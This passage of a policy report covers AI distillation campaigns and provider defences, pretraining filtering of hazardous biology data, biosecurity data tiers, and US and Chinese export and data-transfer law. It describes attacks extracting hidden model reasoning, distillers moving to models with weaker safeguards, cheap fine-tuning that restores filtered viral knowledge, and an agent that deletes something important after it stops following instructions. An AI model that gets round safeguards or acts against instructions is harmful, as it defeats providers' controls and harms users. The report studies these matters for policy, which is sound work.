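The experiment replaced nearly all the old data in each generation, which developers have little reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text, the damage was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In their mathematical model, a form of linear regression, error grew in proportion to the number of generations when synthetic data replaced the old data. When they kept all the data, error never exceeded about 1.64 times its first-generation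 level. They found the same contrast in small language models.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that even 1% synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. But the analysis assumes that synthetic text is a flawed copy of real text, and developers filter the synthetic text they train on. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), several of the same researchers found that using a checker to select good outputs could prevent this problem.

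Developers also have old archives of human text, which blocking crawlers won't take away. Model collapse is a reason to check synthetic data and mix it with human text, but a government can't rely on model collapse to hold back a competent rival.

### Defences and who pays for them

Providers use three main defences: they check who their customers are, limit or block suspicious use, and hide the model's reasoning.

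Anthropic can require identity documents when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Most customers never face the check, but some honest people will lose access because they lack suitable documents or don't want to hand them over. The check also can't stop anyone from using conversations that have already left the service. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude.

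Simple usage limits are poor at separating these campaigns from legitimate use. In the earlier Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described to US lawmakers, more than 25,000 accounts produced 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. That averages about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. At the later peak, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 850 each. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop many businesses. Providers therefore use classifiers, which are models trained to recognise suspicious patterns, to look for similar requests across many accounts.

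Classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic puts the share at under 0.1%, but at that rate a hypothetical service receiving 100 million legitimate requests a day could still block up to 100,000 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for certain blocked requests.

Hiding the reasoning seems to be the most effective defence against copying a model's thinking. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's test attacks to recover protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to developers only in encrypted form, and its newer models reject requests in which someone has changed the conversation that came before the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this may cause programs that shorten old messages or change tools during a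 conversation to fail until their developers rework them. Developers can drop the reasoning instead, but the model may then write many more tokens, which they have to pay for.

O'Shei argues that hidden reasoning also makes agents less safe to use. The first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning, and a company that can't read that reasoning may not notice until the agent has deleted something important. The provider can still monitor the full reasoning, but customers then have to trust the provider to catch problems in the customers' systems.

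The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. This is the hardest defence to justify to honest users, who might receive worse work without knowing it. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when a safeguard quietly made Fable 5 less helpful to people developing leading AI models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how the model treated requests flagged as distillation differently, by openly switching to a weaker model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that, after an outcry from researchers, Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

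By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) put the reduction in harvested data at around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the number of reasoning tokens extracted had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. Anthropic can only estimate the collection it knows about, and some distillers may have begun to evade detection. Even a 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. DeepSeek's examples included full reasoning, however, which is now much harder to collect.

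Distillers who are blocked from one model can also switch to another, including one from a different company. Anthropic found that Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. The surest defence is not to sell access. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which aren't open to the general public, but keeping every strong model private would also shut out honest customers. Legal penalties, such as sanctions on the companies responsible, could discourage distillers without changing the product.

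### Answers to the five questions

1. **Capability lost.** Potentially large in reasoning, coding and agent work for a developer with weak post-training. For the leading Chinese developers, the loss is probably some months of progress in those areas, but nobody has measured it.
2. **Existing copies.** The accused developers already hold millions of exchanges, and resellers hold more. Open-weight models trained on them spread some of the same skills to anyone who downloads them.
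3. **Cost of a substitute.** Low where software can check a model's own answers, or where an open-weight teacher is good enough. It is higher for the newest agent skills, particularly for a developer short of chips.
4. **Lasting value.** Old answers still teach the basics, but a developer trying to keep up needs answers from new models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
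5. **Detection and reversal.** Providers can spot large campaigns in their own records, but small purchases and resold transcripts are much harder to notice. A developer can undo the training by repeating post-training, unless it has already published the model.

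## Withholding a narrow set of dangerous data

Most research on keeping one dangerous ability out of AI models concerns biology, where the same knowledge can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. A developer can filter hazardous documents out of its training set, or the laboratories that produce hazardous data can limit who receives it.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran one of the most detailed public tests of filtering. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how much hazardous biology the text contained. The filter worked in three steps:

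1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining set, stayed in without further checks.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the third step and removed everything the search had flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. A lighter version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% there. Both deliberately erred toward removing too much, so most of what they discarded was probably harmless.

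Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $6,000 at the rental price assumed for Olmo 3.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but tend to accompany dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models trained with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. The filtered models' scores for common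 sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology did not clearly drop.

### Training the knowledge back in

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on threat-related biology for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard, but taught the filtered models nothing hazardous.

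*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in rented chips, provided the attacker already has suitable text. Finding that text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection from the makers of WMDP, who had spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. A filter therefore protects an open-weight model well only if the removed data is hard to get elsewhere.

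### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but none of the safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team points out that a person who has found the right paper can read it without a model. A capable model could still help them understand it, though. This weakness matters more now that many AI agents search the web themselves.

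The models in the experiment were also weak. They handled only text, were not trained as assistants, and saw less than a tenth as many tokens in training as Olmo 3. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxic content were not consistently harder to corrupt. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026) found that deleting post-training examples of unwanted behaviour often failed to remove the behaviour. In some cases, having a different model answer the same prompts removed the behaviour when dropping those prompts did not. Anthropic's research suggests that filtered knowledge can also return through distillation, if a developer filters its web pages but trains on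 an unfiltered model's answers.

### What developers say they filter

Several leading developers have said they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The filtering described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes duplicates, personal details and sexual content from a new model's pretraining data, but it would not keep out virology. The report leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

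Maiwald and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic study among those in which filtering weakened models' abilities in the targeted subject and left other abilities largely intact. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and found that filtering had more effect on larger models. They suggest that a company could give the public a filtered model and give trusted users a full one, which it could make by adding the removed material back at a reasonable cost instead of training a second model from scratch.

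Censors can use the same methods. *Position* (2026), a paper on the political misuse of alignment methods, warns that keyword filters can easily remove a historical event from training data, and that better language models make it easier to remove whole viewpoints. Someone who filters a public dataset can also affect every model trained on it without those models' developers knowing. Publishing the removed documents would let outsiders check for censorship, but it would also give attackers a collection of hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but kept the removed documents private.

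### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a language model trained on DNA instead of words. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

Black and colleagues later fine-tuned the published Evo 2 model on human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model became better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen and at one task involving variants of the COVID-19 virus. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so the test can't show how much of the lost ability came back.

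Maiwald and colleagues filled that gap with ESM-2, a different family of models that learn from protein sequences. They trained versions with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8% of the data. Removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11%, but in the 650-million-parameter model it worsened prediction of viral proteins nearly two thirds as much. Prediction of other proteins barely changed.

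The filter had more effect on larger models. As the models grew from smallest to largest, those trained without viral proteins made only 36% of the normal improvement in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% for other proteins. Most of the loss was in predictions for retroviruses, and predictions for some other virus families hardly changed. A filter can therefore have a large effect on average but little effect on predictions for a particular virus.

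Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The team trained each version only once, and its tests measured how well a model predicts proteins, which is different from the ability to cause harm.

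Even so, the result weakens one argument for open release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that took part in the study, notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason a model is safe to publish. That reasoning fails if anyone can download the missing data, as they can with most viral sequences.

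### Grading biological data by risk

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data before it reaches any developer. They sort it into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
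| 2 | How animal viruses reach new hosts or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular project |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Users who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way. Any model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay on that computer. Existing environments have not hosted large AI training runs, and it would be expensive to build one that could.

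Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own experiments before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would review each decision by a fixed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as publicly funded laboratories, but only to new data.

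Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. But according to the abstract of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), those researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI after a conference. A much smaller group proposed the detailed restrictions.

No government has adopted the levels. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes US federal policy on AI and biological risk as a patchwork. As of August 2026, the White House had not published the revised policy on dangerous biological research that the president ordered in May 2025.

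### What scientists object to

The most concrete objection comes from Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who likes the proposal. His *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the levels to early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories were measuring how the virus bound to human cells, and vaccine makers were using the results. Much of that work would probably have fallen under level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January nobody knew how large the outbreak would become. An exemption that requires a committee's decision could come too late. One remedy would be to lift restrictions automatically when a new human virus appears and let the Board restore them later, though that would release sensitive data before anyone had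 assessed it.

Many scientists have had bad experiences with data access committees. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that applicants find some decisions arbitrary. They propose deadlines and appeals to address these problems, but committees would still have to meet the deadlines.

Nobody yet knows how broad the restrictions need to be. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asks whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover other biological data. The ESM-2 results offer some support for narrow controls, because removing some viral families had little effect on the model's predictions for others. But some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements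 that the upper levels protect. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from unrestricted data.

Data can still be shared under access controls. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that a dataset can meet the usual standards for sharing and still carry restrictions on use. A memo by Judd (2026) proposes tiered access to US federal biological data and argues that tiers would make it safe to open more of it.

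### Why new experiments are easier to withhold

Papers and gene sequences that are already public are stored in databases, web archives and private collections worldwide. AI models have also learned much of the papers' contents. Jassi Pannu, senior author of the *Science* article on biological data governance, told Congress that some language models now outperform expert virologists on a test of practical virology knowledge (Pannu, 2025).

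The laboratory that makes a new set of measurements can initially decide who receives it. If the laboratory withholds the data, a rival may have to repeat the experiments, which takes equipment, skilled staff and time. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). A single carefully measured dataset could therefore make a large difference to a model's capabilities.

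Filtering and access control are stronger together than either is alone. An attacker can undo a filter for less than $100 if the missing data is public, but if the data exists only in a secure environment, the attacker has to steal it, persuade someone to leak it or pay for new experiments. Controls on data may also hold up better than secrecy about software, because an AI agent that can rewrite a tool's code still needs data to train it on. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can recreate a tool from limited published information.

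This advantage lasts only while everyone who can run the experiments cooperates. A laboratory in a country without such rules could publish similar results, and more laboratories could do so if the experiments became cheaper and more automated.

### Answers to the five questions

1. **Capability lost.** Large for recalling specialised facts and for some predictions about viruses, with little damage elsewhere. Much less if the model can look the information up. The published experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.
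2. **Existing copies.** Anyone can get published papers and most viral sequences. Often only one laboratory and its partners hold new measurements.
3. **Cost of a substitute.** Under $100 of computing for the models tested, if the removed data is public. Repeating unpublished experiments would cost far more, unless models learn to do without them.
4. **Lasting value.** Facts about how viruses work stay useful for many years, so a restriction has to last as long, and one leak can end it.
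5. **Detection and reversal.** Access logs and hidden markers may help to trace a leak from a controlled database. Nobody can monitor or recall a model that people have already downloaded.

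## Export control law and training data

A government can also make it illegal to send unpublished data abroad. Export control law has long covered information as well as goods, and both the United States and China have begun applying it to AI models. American rules mostly depend on which controlled item the information helps someone make or use. China's draft rules would also restrict a model because of the data it was trained on.

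### How US rules classify information

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology. The department's detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. Drawings, machine settings and test results can all qualify. An exporter works out whether it needs a licence in three steps:

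1. **Check whether the rules apply.** They exclude published information, which includes anything on a public website, in a library or in a journal that anyone may buy. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions.
2. **Look for an entry on the Commerce Control List.** The list names particular chips, machines, materials and pathogens, and often has a matching entry for the technology required to make them. "Required" covers only the information responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. Anything unlisted falls into a residual class called EAR99.
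3. **Check the buyer and the use.** Most buyers in China can receive EAR99 items without a licence. The exporter needs one if the buyer is on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations under special restrictions, or if it knows the item will serve certain military or weapons purposes.

If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, US export rules treat this as an export to China, called a deemed export, even though nothing has left the country. An AI company that holds a controlled dataset therefore has to limit which of its staff can open it.

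In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied a similar idea to finished models. According to an account cited in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including the company's own non-citizen employees, access to either of two models.

### Three datasets under the rules

US export controls exclude published information, so they don't cover the cleaned web text used to train Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute has published. Even a company on the Entity List may download it. If a developer keeps its own cleaned collection private, the exclusion doesn't cover its labels and quality scores, though the underlying web pages are still public.

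The second dataset is an American vendor's private training environment for office work. The export rules apply to it because the vendor hasn't published it. But no entry on the control list covers simulated offices or advice on contracts, so the environment is almost certainly EAR99, and the vendor can sell it to most Chinese developers without a licence. An environment that teaches an agent to break into computers might be on the list, which covers some technology for developing intrusion software.

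Zhipu is an exception among the buyers because the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. An American vendor would need a licence to send Zhipu anything subject to the export rules, even a simulated booking system, and Commerce would presumptively refuse one. Zhipu could legally download the same environment if the vendor posted it on a public website, but few vendors would give away a product they want to sell.

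The third dataset records the settings of a chipmaking machine on the control list, along with the defects that each setting produced. A manufacturer that wants to train a model to tune such machines needs a licence to send the records to China if they contain information required for the controlled performance, whether the recipient plans to train a model on them or read them. The rules don't specify when a model trained on the records becomes controlled technology. A cautious manufacturer would treat the model as controlled if users can get the settings out of it.

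| Dataset | Do the rules apply? | Likely class | Licence for a Chinese buyer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published web text | No | None | No |
| Private office environment | Yes | EAR99 | Only for listed buyers and certain uses |
| Unpublished records of a controlled machine | Yes | Listed technology | Yes |

Export control law can already restrict some narrow, dangerous datasets. For example, unpublished methods for producing a listed pathogen may need a licence, although viral sequences in public databases don't. The law is much less useful for slowing a rival's general progress in AI, because data such as example answers that a lawyer writes for training has nothing to do with a controlled item.

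Commerce could write a new entry for training environments, but would have to define them first. A broad definition would cover ordinary business software and teaching material, and a vendor could redesign its product to avoid a narrow one. Commerce can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022. This is faster than writing a new rule, but competitors can still make the same sale until they get letters too.

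### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, was the closest the United States came to a general export regime for AI. It required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. It also created an export control entry, 4E091, for the parameters of certain advanced closed models, as a Chinese translation published by the research institute CCID (2025) describes. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open ones.

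The rule had no entry for training datasets, which stayed under the ordinary export control tests. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send a model's parameters abroad but not the unpublished data used to train it.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. US policy has since concentrated on chips. A rule of 16 November 2026 blocks Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in December to add three more chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

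### The Berman Amendment and the First Amendment

The president can also restrict trade by declaring an emergency and imposing sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Congress limited this power in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using IEEPA to block imports or exports of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs and news feeds. In 1994 Congress extended the protection to every format and medium.

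A finished archive of news articles fits that description well. Data written to order probably doesn't, because the Treasury reads the amendment as protecting only works that are already complete when the parties make the deal. A vendor could therefore have a good defence if it sold a finished set of essays, but a poor one if it hired lawyers to write new ones for the buyer. The government could argue that even the finished set is a component for building software rather than a publication. That argument has some force for software that simulates an office, but much less for essays a person could read.

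In 2020, federal judges blocked the Trump administration from using emergency powers under IEEPA to restrict TikTok, partly because the restrictions would have indirectly limited the videos and messages that users share, which the Berman amendment protects. In 2024, Congress targeted TikTok's Chinese ownership with a separate law that didn't depend on IEEPA. A restriction on training data could likewise avoid the amendment if it were based on a separate law or on the 2018 export control act, which the amendment doesn't limit.

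The First Amendment is harder to avoid because it binds Congress as well. A data vendor challenging export controls could cite two cases. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment also protects computer source code.

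The government can still win in court if it has a strong enough reason and a suitably narrow rule. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, relying on the danger of China collecting Americans' data. A ban on selling certain unpublished datasets to companies in one country would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. A law requiring a licence to publish text or code would be unlikely to survive, since judges are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance. Export law could therefore do little to restrict public web text, even if Congress removed the exclusion for published information.

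### Bills and sanctions against distillation

Members of Congress have proposed separate measures against distillation. Hansen notes that US law doesn't explicitly prohibit it. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak against large, state-linked campaigns.

The main proposal is H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April 2026. As introduced, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as using queries to take a closed American model's capabilities, without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model. The queries must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that forbid training on the model's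 outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, or from how their timing matches another model's development.

The process in the introduced bill works as follows:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department identifies the attackers and the foreign resellers who supply them with accounts.
2. The State Department publishes a list of the attackers.
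3. Within 210 days, a committee of government agencies votes on whether to put certain attackers and resellers on the Entity List.
4. The president may also use IEEPA to freeze the property of the companies identified.

The third step requires a vote only on attacks that take place after the first assessment ends. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other companies accused in 2026 could avoid that vote if they stopped before the assessment ended, although the president could still sanction them for earlier attacks.

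The definition of an attacker is also wide, covering any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack, wherever they live. A French start-up or a Canadian student who trained a small model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms could qualify. Because breaching those terms is enough, an AI company could widen the bill's reach by rewriting them. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

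FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, backs the bill because distillation lets Chinese developers get around controls on chips. The House foreign affairs committee approved the bill on 22 April, and the White House issued a memo on distillation the next day (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The committee voted 43 to 0 for an amended version, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The full House had apparently not voted by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass the bill and the government to put the accused companies on the Entity List.

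Other proposals are milder. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one that would have the government write guidance on countering distillation. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) announces another that would make it easier for AI companies to share information about attacks. Neither would punish distillers directly, but shared information could help a provider recognise a campaign that previously targeted a competitor.

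The Commerce Department could use the Entity List without a new law. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it had taken no such action over distillation by mid-October. In June it also put off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion office (2026).

A listing might do little to stop distillation. Commerce has traditionally treated online use of software as a service, not an export, though its June order to Anthropic was stricter. Distillers who already use disguised accounts could also keep doing so. But American vendors would need a licence to send a listed distiller any unpublished training environment. For a developer such as Moonshot, a penalty for distillation could therefore work as a ban on buying expert data.

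### China's draft export catalogue

China controls AI exports mainly through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) explains that a separate law covers goods and technology with military uses. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The AI entries cover models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The proposal leaves out technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

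Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) counts 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies across AI, medicine and solar power. The controls would not cover access to a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests). Installing such a model on a customer's servers abroad would need a licence, though Xinhua (2026) reports that approval could be automatic for installation on a Chinese company's own overseas cloud.

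The data used to train a model can determine how the ministry treats it, although none of the AI entries that Chinese media have described covers a dataset by itself. According to the text quoted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of models that provide services after training on China's "core data". Training on "important data", a less sensitive class, would make a model's export restricted. Chinese data law defines both classes by the harm that misuse could do to national security and other public interests. 玉渊谭天 (2026), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, stresses that both tests apply regardless of the model's size.

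A model is also restricted if it takes more than 10^26 operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The withdrawn American rule used the same limit on training operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the larger Olmo 3 model needed only about 10^24, a hundredth of that limit. A model of that size trained on secret military records would meet none of these three criteria, so only the data test would restrict its export.

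Rong Zhihui (2026), writing in the magazine 南风窗, says Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. ERNIE is closed, so the exclusion for public technology doesn't cover it. DeepSeek has already published its V4-Pro model and is largely unaffected.

The data test is harder to apply than a parameter count, because an official can't easily tell from a finished model whether core data went into it. Enforcement would depend on the developer's training records, which Chinese authorities can demand within China. Because API access is excluded from the controls, a foreign company could also distil a restricted Chinese model by querying it, as Chinese companies did with Claude. The ministry's explanation of the exclusion mentions only restricted models, so the exclusion may not cover a prohibited model trained on core data.

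China's new rules on outbound investment, in force since July 2026, mention data more directly. Investors may not export prohibited technology "and related data", and they need permission to export restricted technology and its related data, according to the law firm 中伦 (2026). They also can't transfer either kind of technology by sending engineers abroad or training foreign staff. Like the American rules, these rules cover data connected to a listed technology. A company selling unrelated office records would need to consider China's data laws instead.

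Before publishing the draft, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the companies' most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In that account, the talks did not concern sales of training data.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December. From 16 October until the final version takes effect, companies must register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licences by 23 October.

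## Cross-border data transfer law and training data

Export control law covers items such as chipmaking machines, while data transfer law covers records about people and limits when a company may send them abroad. The United States wrote its main rule to hinder foreign spies, the EU wrote its rules to protect privacy, and China had both aims. These laws can keep a foreign developer from training on the records, but mostly as a side effect.

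### The US Data Security Program

President Biden signed Executive Order 14117 in February 2024, and the Justice Department's rule under it, known as the Data Security Program, took effect on 8 April 2025. Proskauer's *DOJ Begins Enforcement of New Data Security Program* (2025) lists the six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also applies to "covered persons", such as companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by them, and people who live there. A Chinese citizen living in the United States normally isn't a covered person, although showing controlled technology to the same person can count as an export to China.

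The Department of Justice's rule, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), prohibits selling or licensing bulk data to a covered person, as well as any vendor, employment or investment deal that gives a covered person access to bulk genetic data. It allows other vendor, employment and investment deals only if the American company meets federal security requirements. When an American company sells bulk data to a buyer in another country, such as France, the contract must forbid resale to the six countries, and the company must report any breach within 14 days of learning of it.

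The rule applies only above certain volumes, counted over the previous 12 months.

| Data about Americans | Covered if it describes more than |
| --- | --- |
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Large-scale protein, gene-activity and similar data | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
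| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

There is no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for sensitive data that a seller markets as being about federal employees.

Suppose an American vendor sells a Shanghai developer a simulated clinic, in which an AI agent practises booking appointments and billing insurers. The sale is illegal if the clinic contains the real records of more than 10,000 American patients, even with every name removed. The vendor can't avoid the limit by selling 6,000 records in March and 5,000 in October, because sales to the same buyer are added together. Including the patients' genome data would lower the limit to 100 people, since the lowest threshold applies to a mixed dataset.

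The rule excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so it doesn't cover most of the expert-written tasks and training environments that Chinese developers buy. A vendor can sell a simulated clinic with a million patients, for example, if the patients are invented. Dagher wants to extend the program to cover these tasks and environments.

The rule also excludes data lawfully available to the public, but processing public material can bring it under the rule. In one of the department's examples, a company scrapes public photos and turns them into face scans to train facial-recognition software. The scans count as biometric identifiers, so hiring a project manager in a country of concern to run the database is a restricted transaction.

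Company email is harder to classify. A name with an email address doesn't count as a linked identifier, but a name with an email address and an IP address does, and mail systems often record all three. An archive with more than 100,000 correspondents could be covered even if the messages are routine.

### Few signs of enforcement

The Justice Department began enforcing the rule in July 2025. Violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *DOJ Poised to Pounce on Data Security Violators*. But *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, August 2026) says the program had "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025. Licata, who helped run the program and wants it to survive, urges officials to bring the first civil cases. The department estimated that the program needed about $15 million a year, but the administration requested nothing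 for it for fiscal year 2027.

Private plaintiffs have also cited the rule. Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action in California that accuses Google of sharing users' sensitive information with the Chinese retailer Temu.

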